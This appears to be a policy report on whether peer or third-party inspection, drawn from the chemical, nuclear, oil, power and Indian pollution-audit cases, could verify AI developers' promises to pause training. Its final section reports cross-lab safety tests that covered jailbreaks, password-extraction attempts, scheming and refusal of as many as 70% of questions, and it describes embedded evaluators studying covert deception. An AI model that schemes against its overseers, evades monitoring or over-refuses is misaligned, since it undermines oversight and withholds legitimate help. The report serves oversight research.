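Nobody can say how US nuclear plants would have performed without INPO, because every operator joined. Many DNA makers stayed out of the IGSC, but nobody has tracked over the years how well members and non-members screen. The US chemical industry offers a better test because most companies never joined its code of conduct, Responsible Care, and the code ran for more than a decade before it introduced compulsory outside checks. Federal law required larger plants to report their pollution both before and after the checks began.

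### A code that members marked themselves on

The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that runs Responsible Care, dates the code's launch to 1988, while King and Lenox count from October 1989, when the members ratified it. The industry badly needed to improve its reputation, as the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The association made the code a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies, which produced most of the industry's output.

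The code prescribed more than 100 management practices rather than specific results. For example, it required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results.

The association gradually added some peer pressure. At first, only a hired consultant knew how each member was doing, according to Nash. In 1996 the board decided to give the names of the laggards to one of its committees. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show them the list, much as INPO ranks nuclear operators for their chief executives.

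From the mid-1990s, members could also ask for a mild form of peer inspection. A consultant put together a team of managers from the chemical industry and at least one person from the local community. The team interviewed staff to find out whether the company had, for example, a plan for dealing with a spill on the road, but it did not judge whether the plan would work.

In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, ran a simpler test of whether members were keeping their promise to tell the public about their environmental and safety policies. It telephoned 192 of their plants with nine questions. 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give the information that the code required. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*,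 take this as a sign that the peer reviews had not worked as expected. But the reviews were optional and the review teams did not audit compliance, so the survey is weak evidence of what a serious peer inspection would achieve.

### Members' pollution before the outside checks

Since 1987, larger American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

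Some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which a smaller spill legally counts as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted total with the total they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

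On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. But companies choose whether to join, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their pollution. King and Lenox therefore repeated the analysis using fixed effects, a method that compares each plant or company with its own record over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between them. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. This analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect a small effect. King and Lenox are more confident that the code did not help than that it did harm.

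King and Lenox also found that the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned critics' attention towards the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution at non-members' plants, and comparing members with non-members makes the programme look less effective than it was.

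#### A second way of dealing with the choice to join

Two economists reached a harsher conclusion in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies, covering 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join. This method relies on a factor that affects whether a company joins but has no other influence on pollution at the plant in question, and it uses only the variation in membership that this factor explains.

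The economists tried two sets of such factors. The first was the characteristics of a company's other plants, which might lead head office to join for reasons unrelated to the plant under study. The second combined two factors, whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed and how common participation was in its industry.

Joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of normal progress. Pollution intensity, which allows for how much a plant produces, was 15.1% higher.

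These figures depend on the chosen factors having no other link to a plant's pollution, which is open to doubt. A head office that tolerates dirty practices at one plant may well tolerate them at another, whether or not the company is a member. Still, neither analysis found any sign that the code made members cleaner. The result also fits the theory that firms slacken once membership protects them from criticism.

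All this research relies on companies' own reports of their emissions. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully than other companies and so looked dirtier than they were.

#### Accidents tell a different story

Responsible Care looked better on accidents. Li and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of data for 1988 to 2001, which found that joining led to significantly fewer accidents. They fitted a similar model to data for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit. The code may have helped mainly in its early years, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

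The contrast with pollution makes sense if companies follow a code most closely where it also serves their own interests. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and injures its staff, so the company benefits from advice on preventing one. Much of the damage from pollution falls on other people. A promise to hold back AI training is more like a promise to pollute less, because the company that keeps it bears the burden and others share the benefit.

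### What changed when certification became compulsory

In 2002 the trade association decided to require certification by outside auditors. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited research by him and Lenox with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. Certification took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years.

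The change allowed a better comparison, called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much members changed after certification and subtract how much non-members changed over the same years. This removes the effect of a recession or new law that affects both groups equally. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification.

#### Pollution after certification

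Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied this method to 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They also used instrumental variables to account for the choice to join. They found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions.

The averages in an earlier draft under the same title, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), could easily lead someone to the opposite conclusion. Average emissions at members' plants fell from about 190,000 pounds a year before certification to 120,000 afterwards, while those at other plants fell from 98,000 to 80,000. Members therefore cut over 50,000 pounds more per plant, which makes the audits look effective.

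But members' plants started with much larger emissions, and a few very large polluters can dominate an average. On a logarithmic scale, which compares proportional changes, emissions from a typical plant fell by roughly half in both groups. An even earlier version of the work had reported a significant benefit, and Li and colleagues cited it in their 2014 draft as evidence that certification reduces pollution, a claim the published paper does not support.

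The December 2013 draft could still have missed a small benefit. After allowing for other differences between plants, it estimated that certification raised members' emissions by about 5%, but the margin of error ran from a decrease of about 12% to an increase of 26%. Members' plants also improved relative to the others in 2009 and 2010, possibly because certification takes several years to work or because the recession affected the two groups differently.

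#### Accidents after certification

Two of the same economists worked on the equivalent study of accidents. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They had reached the same conclusion in a 2014 draft, which covered 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010.

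The draft also shows how limited the evidence was. The 1,460 plants had only 150 recorded accidents in 16 years, 55 of them at members' plants. Members had no accidents in 2004, the year before certification became compulsory, and none in 2009. With so few accidents, a year can have none by chance, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable.

In a given year, a member's plant had about a 0.8% chance of an accident. The draft estimated that certification raised this by 0.09 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.6. Certification could have halved accidents without the researchers detecting it. "No significant effect" here means that the effect is unknown, which is a weaker finding than the one for pollution.

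Li and colleagues checked whether companies' choice to join had distorted the result. They estimated each company's likelihood of joining from factors such as its size and whether it was publicly traded, then corrected for this in the accident comparison. The correction made no real difference. Most members had joined long before anyone announced certification, so they could hardly have joined because of it.

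The researchers were less able to account for companies leaving the scheme, because the trade association refused to tell them which companies had been members between 2002 and 2004. They assumed that any company on both the 2001 and 2005 lists had stayed throughout, and dropped the later records of companies missing from the 2005 list. If some members quit to avoid the auditors, the study can't show what happened at their plants. Withholding the membership records was also somewhat at odds with the scheme's aim of winning public trust.

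Government inspections seem to have done better. In the draft, plants that federal or state safety inspectors had visited more often in earlier years had fewer accidents, as did plants that had recently paid larger fines. Inspections may not explain all of this difference. Accidents often trigger inspections, and a plant that has just had a rare accident is unlikely to have another soon, so its record would usually look better after a visit even if the inspectors had achieved nothing.

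#### What the auditors were certifying

The simplest explanation for the disappointing results is that the auditors did not check pollution. Vidovic and colleagues explain that certification required a company to have procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but did not limit its emissions. Many companies may also have had little left to change, since government rules covered 75% of the original code's requirements by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

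Research on a similar certificate, ISO 14001, is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies, one by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash and one by Michael Toffel, which found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others. Those plants had volunteered for certification, though, whereas Responsible Care required it of every member. Companies that volunteer may already be planning to improve. The studies tried to allow for this, but a mandatory scheme gives better evidence of how audits affect unwilling companies.

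Third-party audits now cover nearly 1,200 member facilities, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The association also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, we can't tell whether the audits contributed to the cut.

An AI developer could pass an audit of this kind by showing that it had a written policy on delaying training and a committee to oversee it, but its rivals would want to know how it was using its chips.

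### Does the threat of expulsion keep worse firms out?

An inspection scheme can affect which companies apply as well as how members behave. Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries to see which kinds of company each attracted. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises the results, which cover more than 4,000 American firms.

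Firms that polluted more were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. A company that expects to fail an inspection has little reason to join a body that will publicly expel it.

This evidence is weaker than the large number of firms suggests. Data on the firms can show who joined each programme, but there are only four programmes to compare on whether they expel members, and these differ in many other ways. The textile industry's code, for example, was optional, and about a third of the association's members took part. According to Nash, the participants tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's that had codes of their own. A clean textile firm might join to impress these customers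 even if the association never expelled anyone. Lenox himself presents the link with expulsion as speculation.

Even if he is right, keeping bad firms out is much less useful for restraint than for reputation. A club of clean chemical companies can tell customers that its members are better than the rest, but a pause in AI training fails if one reckless developer does not join.

### The Gujarat trial: changing who hires the auditor

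Studies of Responsible Care cannot fully correct for the fact that companies chose to join. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the treatment at random. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client. Auditors could also save money by writing down a convenient number instead of measuring properly.

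The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the usual rules for two years.

| | Usual system | System in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed fee |
| Re-checks | None as a matter of routine | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings |
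| Reward for accuracy | None | Auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy in the second year |

#### How bad the usual audits were

Under the usual system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

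These numbers give an approximate detection rate, which is missing for nuclear inspections. If 59 factories in 100 are over the limit and auditors report only seven, they detect about 12% of breaches, even if all seven reports are correct. The other 93 factories receive a clean report, although 52 of them are over the limit. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit only from 59% to 56%, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the audits, which cost money.

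#### What the new system achieved

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. In the example, that would cut the 52 false reports to about ten and raise the detection rate from 12% to 83%. A factory with a clean report would then have about a 20% chance of being over the limit.

Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. The factories were assigned to the two systems at random, so their own choices cannot explain it either.

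Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The researchers had independent teams measure pollution at factories in both groups at the end of the trial, so this result did not depend on the auditors' honesty. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the largest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme cases.

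This is the best available evidence that better inspection changes what companies do. But the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their readings were re-checked, all at the same time, so nobody can tell from the main comparison how much each change contributed. Assigning auditors at random, for example, might achieve little if they knew that nobody would repeat their readings.

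### Who should choose, pay and re-check the inspectors

The case against letting a company choose its own inspector is strong. Gujarat's auditors were third parties with no ownership ties to the factories, but they were not independent because they needed the factories' business, and most of their reports on dirty factories were false. An auditor hired by an AI developer to confirm that the developer has paused would face the same temptation to report falsely, so rivals should give the auditor's certificate little weight.

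Payment from a common pool removes part of that temptation if the inspected companies can't cut off the money when they dislike a report. INPO meets this condition only partly, because its members control its budget. The Gujarat factories had no say over the pool, so the trial is stronger evidence for an independently controlled fund than for INPO's arrangement.

Re-checks have to be done by people who can expose the first inspector's errors, and they have to be random so that the inspector can't predict which readings will be repeated. This need not be expensive, because a modest number of repeat visits is enough to mean that any reading could be re-checked. Responsible Care's auditors faced no comparable test of whether their certificates matched what the plants released.

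Nobody has run a similar trial with inspectors from competing firms. The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to be lenient, and the reforms aimed to remove it. An engineer from a rival AI company might have the opposite motive, to exaggerate a minor breach and keep a competitor idle. Random re-checks could also catch exaggeration, because they expose any inaccurate report, but the trial did not test this.

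The factories in the trial also had to submit to audits required by the government, and the regulator could punish them for what the auditors found. A voluntary scheme for AI developers could copy the way Gujarat assigned and paid its auditors without gaining either of those powers, and might then produce honest reports that nobody acted on.

#### Why pollution is easier to measure than abstention

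A re-check works in Gujarat because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, which stands in a known place and smokes on most working days. If one engineer records 140 units of dust and another records 300, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. King and Lenox could study American chemical plants only because the government made the plants report their emissions publicly, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries.

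When an AI developer has promised not to start a training run, inspectors at its declared sites should find none. A second inspection of those sites can expose a dishonest inspector, but it cannot detect a run at an undeclared site.

Secret training runs would also be rare, like chemical accidents, and measuring whether inspections reduce rare events takes data from a great many companies. If inspections cut the yearly chance that a developer breaks its promise from 10% to 5%, five developers over ten years would be expected to commit five breaches without inspections and two or three with them. Luck could easily produce a gap of that size, even if every breach were discovered. There will never be enough frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat trial on them.

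If developers agreed on a numerical limit, such as a cap on computing power per project, inspectors could take readings at each declared site and a second team could repeat some of them. Gujarat's reforms address one part of the problem, which is whether inspectors report their readings honestly.

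## What happened when other industries copied the nuclear model

Other industries have tried to copy INPO, and their experience is direct evidence of which features work elsewhere. In August 2010, Claims Journal interviewed nuclear executives and attributed INPO's success to chief executives' active involvement and to tough private criticism, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. If that were right, any industry with willing chief executives could build an equivalent.

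### Offshore oil: a safety body inside the trade association

In April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to recommend changes. The commission found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. It concluded that the danger came partly from the industry's culture and regulation, and considered whether oil companies should create their own INPO.

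It expected the motive to carry over, because the spill had shown that the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performers. Oil companies could also easily afford such a body. The government could even make membership a condition of drilling on the outer continental shelf, since it controls the oil there.

Other features looked harder to copy. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use few designs, while drilling rigs move between very different sites and their technology keeps changing. Oil companies range from global giants to small independents. They might not want competitors' staff to see their technology, and they would need assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. But the commission noted that nuclear operators had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, so initial divisions would not necessarily prevent the oil industry from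 copying the model.

The commission's firmest condition was that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association that wrote the industry's safety standards and also lobbied on the industry's behalf. One industry representative said that API's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could meet. API had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required complete safety management systems at companies. The commission wanted the body's own staff to carry out inspections alongside experts on loan from the industry, starting with the riskiest wells. It suggested that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers.

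#### What the industry built

In March 2011, API announced the Center for Offshore Safety and placed it inside its own standards and certification arm. API stressed that this arm had separate funding (24/7 Wall St., *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*, 2011). More than a decade later, API was still administering the center (Winter, *Safety first, safety always*, 2022). The federal regulator had endorsed API's response to the crisis (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz), which may help explain why API kept control.

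The Center also inspects differently from INPO. Its job is to make sure that third-party auditors meet the goals of its certification programme, according to Environmental Expert's *Center for Offshore Safety (COS)*. The auditors examine a company's safety management system, so a good result shows mainly that the company has sound procedures. Members also send the Center safety data, but anonymously, so a chief executive can't tell from the published figures which competitor is doing badly. The figures therefore don't embarrass poor performers as INPO's rankings do.

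Membership in the Center is voluntary. In 2016, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* repeated the commission's call for an independent body, and suggested creating it by separating the Center from API and requiring companies that work in the Gulf to join. The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied that he would love everybody to be a member, but that all companies could already use its tools (Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*). The Center later found that cost was the biggest barrier to membership and dropped its dues for companies that belonged to API, according to Hart Energy's *Safety First, Safety Always*. This made joining easier but tied the Center more closely to the trade association.

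Members accounted for 78% of offshore activity in 2024, but the blog Bud's Offshore Energy found large gaps in the Center's data. Members included only two drilling contractors and none of the contractors that run production platforms. The Center's reports for 2020 to 2024 included only three of the 12 deaths that the regulator classed as occupational. Six of the nine missing deaths occurred at sites run by non-members. At least one occurred during work for a member in 2024, a year for which the Center reported no deaths. If voluntary reports can miss a death, which is hard to hide, they are likely to miss much more of what a company wants to hide.

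Offshore safety may still have improved. In a later report, the National Academies counted the Center among several "strong, positive improvements" since the spill. The others included a new regulator devoted to safety, better training in controlling wells, and the safety management rule that API had resisted, which the National Academies considered potentially the most significant reform. Because these changes happened together, nobody can tell how much the Center contributed.

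### Electricity transmission: reviews that stay private

In 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. At the time, utilities followed reliability standards voluntarily. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make the standards compulsory. In *The quest for continuous improvement* (Cusack, 2023), John Loftis of the North American Transmission Forum (NATF) says the law led utilities to stop discussing their problems with one another, because they feared regulators would find them in breach. A group of large utilities founded the organisation that became NATF so that they could talk in confidence.

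The threat of federal penalties strengthened INPO, but in electricity transmission it first made utilities less open. Peer review gave them a private place to be honest. Utilities faced more than 1,000 compulsory requirements, and a single violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to *North American Transmission Forum (NATF) Peer Review*, an account by Platte River Power Authority, a Colorado utility.

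Cusack, writing for the North Dakota utility Minnkota, describes NATF's review of the company in June 2023. Nearly 50 people, including staff from other utilities and NATF's own facilitators, spent four days with the company. They covered nine areas, including cybersecurity, protective equipment and control of trees around power lines. About 40 of Minnkota's specialists explained their work, and some reviewers toured a substation. At the end, the reviewers presented strengths, weaknesses and recommendations to an audience that included the chief executive.

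NATF shares a utility's good practices with other members, while the recommendations are for the utility itself. Reviewers come back later to check progress. Neither utility mentions a grade or a penalty for a poor result in its account.

Minnkota joined NATF in 2015 and had its first review in 2023, although Platte River wrote that members had to take part in one every three years. NATF approved the review in 2019, four years ahead, and Minnkota started planning at once. Such long notice does little harm when a company wants advice, but it would ruin an inspection meant to catch a company breaking a promise.

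Platte River's experience suggests that peer reviewers can offer something an official audit does not. In February 2015, auditors enforcing the compulsory standards received 1,593 files on infrastructure security alone and found no violation that led to enforcement. Peer reviewers came in August, and staff then spent several months studying their reports and planning improvements. But both public accounts come from the utilities under review, and there seems to be no independent study of whether NATF's reviews prevent blackouts. Such a study would also have to separate the reviews' effect from that of the compulsory standards.

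### Japan: chief executives in the room

Japan's nuclear operators had tried to copy INPO before the Fukushima accident. In an exchange of views with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (transcript, 2014), Takao Fujie, who helped to lead both the earlier body and its successor, JANSI, explained why the first attempt failed. The earlier body had no written guarantee of independence and had to ask for each piece of information. Managers at the power companies put off anything they did not want to do.

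In November 2012, the operators replaced it with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI). This time the chief executives agreed to written principles that gave JANSI free access to safety information, control over its staffing and budget, and the power to recommend a shutdown. Review teams would spend about two weeks at a plant and return after two years, according to JANSI (2013). The chief executives would meet about four times a year to hear its recommendations and commit to improvements in front of one another.

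JANSI later adopted INPO's five-grade ratings and showed them to the assembled chief executives. Its chairman described this incentive as "driven by honor and shame" (Webster (2022), in *Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI)*). Every operator's chief executive had sat on JANSI's board since 2018. JANSI had carried out 25 peer reviews in almost ten years. Webster thought that senior leaders understood and supported its work, but that plant staff understood it less well.

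#### Did JANSI gain INPO's influence?

There are some signs that it did. By 2014, chief executives hardly ever missed its meetings. JANSI had drawn 350 lessons from ten reports on Fukushima and planned to leave the follow-up to later reviews. But the companies' senior nuclear executives asked it to put more pressure on them, so JANSI asked every plant what had been done about 23 of the most important lessons. Most companies replied that they had acted or planned to, though this was their own account.

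At the same 2014 meeting, Toyoshi Fuketa, a member of the regulator's commission, repeatedly asked what JANSI thought of the safety culture at Tokyo Electric, which was cleaning up the wrecked Fukushima plant. JANSI's head, Shojiro Matsuura, said JANSI was too weak to steer the clean-up and might collapse if it tried. INPO eventually confronted a large member over Peach Bottom, but there seems to be no public example of JANSI doing the same.

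JANSI copied INPO's secrecy too. Matsuura compared publishing a plant's results to a private tutor announcing a pupil's bad marks. Fuketa called JANSI a "stealth organisation" because outsiders could see that it was active but not what it found. In the United States, the NRC can read INPO's reports. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority asked for similar access in 2016, but JANSI had to follow WANO's confidentiality rules, and WANO's governing board refused in February 2019. In January 2020, Fuketa, by then the authority's chairman, expressed strong dissatisfaction with the delay. JANSI answered that there was not yet enough trust between the parties, according to records the authority published.

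#### The Hamaoka fraud

In January 2026, it emerged that Chubu Electric had manipulated earthquake data while seeking permission to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant. A whistleblower had alerted the regulator in February 2025, according to NDTV's *Japan's Most Dangerous Nuclear Plant Operator Admits That It Manipulated Earthquake Safety*. The company had reported using one method to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face, but had used another. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported that the company kept manipulating data after the regulator began investigating.

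Chubu Electric's president, Kingo Hayashi, was on JANSI's board in 2022. He may not have known about the fraud, but his membership shows that putting chief executives on the board does not guarantee honesty lower down in their companies.

JANSI's reviews concentrate on how companies run their plants, so it would be unfair to treat Hamaoka as simply a failure of peer inspection. Sugiyama (2026), a member of the regulator's commission, told the *JANSI Annual Conference 2026* that peer review of the data in licence applications seemed hard to achieve. Sugiyama also thought that officials could not realistically review an application on the assumption that it contained lies. But Fuketa had noticed a related gap in 2014, when he pointed out that JANSI's plans for analysing risk did not mention the need to estimate natural hazards accurately. After the fraud came to light, another industry body,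 ATENA, asked the other operators how they had chosen their earthquake data and found no deliberate underestimates.

### Which differences mattered?

| | Offshore oil | Electricity transmission | Japanese nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | High: one spill led to a drilling moratorium | High: failures can spread across the grid | High: one accident led to the shutdown of every reactor |
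| Direct rivalry | High | Low: most utilities serve separate areas | Fairly low: most began as regional monopolies |
| Number of firms | Many, of very different sizes | Dozens | About ten |
| Link to insurance | None known | None known | Under discussion in 2014 |
| Regulator in the background | Requires safety management systems, but not membership | Can fine utilities heavily | Decides whether reactors may restart |

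All three industries had shared loss and a government regulator, so having them can't explain why the results differed. Rivalry fits the results better, since oil companies compete most directly and ended up with the weakest form of peer inspection. But offshore oil also had the most firms and a powerful trade association that already wrote the safety standards, and either of these could have produced the same result.

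Insurance may be the most important feature that nobody has clearly copied. INPO's link with the operators' insurer affects more than premiums, although JANSI's leaders played it down in 2014, saying that American executives cared more about honour than about premiums. The commission reported that an operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and that the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing the operator's cover. This could explain why no US operator has left, whereas many offshore companies never joined the Center. US law in 2010 also generally capped an offshore company's liability for damages at $75 million per spill, not counting clean-up costs, which weakened the financial pressure to prevent spills.

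Regulators also treated the three bodies differently. The offshore regulator could have made membership compulsory but did not, and Japan's regulator struggled even to read the reports. If INPO's strength comes partly from its relationship with the NRC, an industry can't reproduce that strength by copying INPO alone.

Three cases are far too few to test these explanations, since the five factors in the table would give 32 combinations even if each could only be high or low. The evidence also differs in kind: deaths missing from a database in oil, satisfied participants in electricity, and executives' attendance in Japan. Timing complicates the comparison too, because Matsuura said that INPO took about 15 years to produce results, and Japanese reviewers spent much of JANSI's early life visiting plants that were not running. None of the three industries combines a handful of firms with fierce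 direct competition, as frontier AI does.

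## What outsiders can now see inside AI companies

Frontier AI developers compete more fiercely than nuclear operators or transmission companies, but some have already let outsiders examine their work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In late 2026 both companies agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their offices, and they were planning an industry standards body with Google.

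### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results. This is the closest frontier developers have come to peer inspection, because competitors' staff did the testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models without visiting each other's offices. According to OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), its researchers reached two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, through the public interface that outside software developers use. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests. In one test, OpenAI's researchers gave a model a password, told it to keep the password secret and then tried to trick it into revealing it. Both Claude models resisted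 every attempt, as did OpenAI's o3.

OpenAI compared the Claude models with four of its own on four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Putting a developer's standing instructions ahead of a user's | About as well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
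| Avoiding made-up facts | Refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more |
| Not scheming against the people in charge | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3, while Opus 4 did less well |

VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks, and that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

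The rivals seem to have treated each other fairly. OpenAI published results in which Claude beat OpenAI's models, although it also promoted improvements in its newer GPT-5. It warned that the comparisons were not exact, because human testers had developed some of the attacks on particular models and then reused them on others, which might have different weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader.

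Each company also faced tests it had not written. Anthropic's tests included scenarios about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI found these less conventional scenarios valuable. Outside tests offer some protection against the kind of shared assumption that hid the damage at Davis-Besse. But many of Anthropic's tests closely matched OpenAI's own research interests, so the two companies may still share blind spots.

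When OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's AI systems, the testers could see only how finished products behaved, so they could not have told whether a rival had stopped training. The results were public, and a bad one carried no penalty beyond embarrassment. The company being tested also controlled the testers' access. The month the findings came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

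OpenAI called its exercise with Anthropic a pilot and thought that more standardised testing software would make later rounds easier. But in a joint exercise in early 2026, an outside evaluator, METR, did the testing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw "chain of thought", the working that a model writes out before it answers. This gave METR a much deeper view than OpenAI and Anthropic had given each other.

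#### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Competitors also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new abilities.

INPO passes similar lessons between nuclear plants, but it also sends inspectors to check whether the plants have acted on them. The Forum does not appear to inspect its members, so each company learns only what the others choose to share. Even a company that reported every flaw it found could be breaking a promise not to train a model.

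### Evaluators inside the building

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps to slow AI development. First, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

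Amodei called embedded evaluators the "key step" for verifying any promise to slow down. They would check whether a company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk reports, but it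 can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

Anthropic also works with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. These evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it financially.

Anthropic's stated reason for bringing in evaluators is that it wants to be publicly accountable but considers some information, such as details of its computing and training, too commercially sensitive to publish. A rival would need this information to tell whether Anthropic had paused. If Anthropic won't show it to competitors, an embedded evaluator may be the only outsider who can examine it for them.

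#### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms appear in that announcement, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Terms also appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

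| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
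| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Anthropic gives METR's staff broad access based on who they are, while OpenAI gives assessors what it thinks a particular study needs, such as training data or saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

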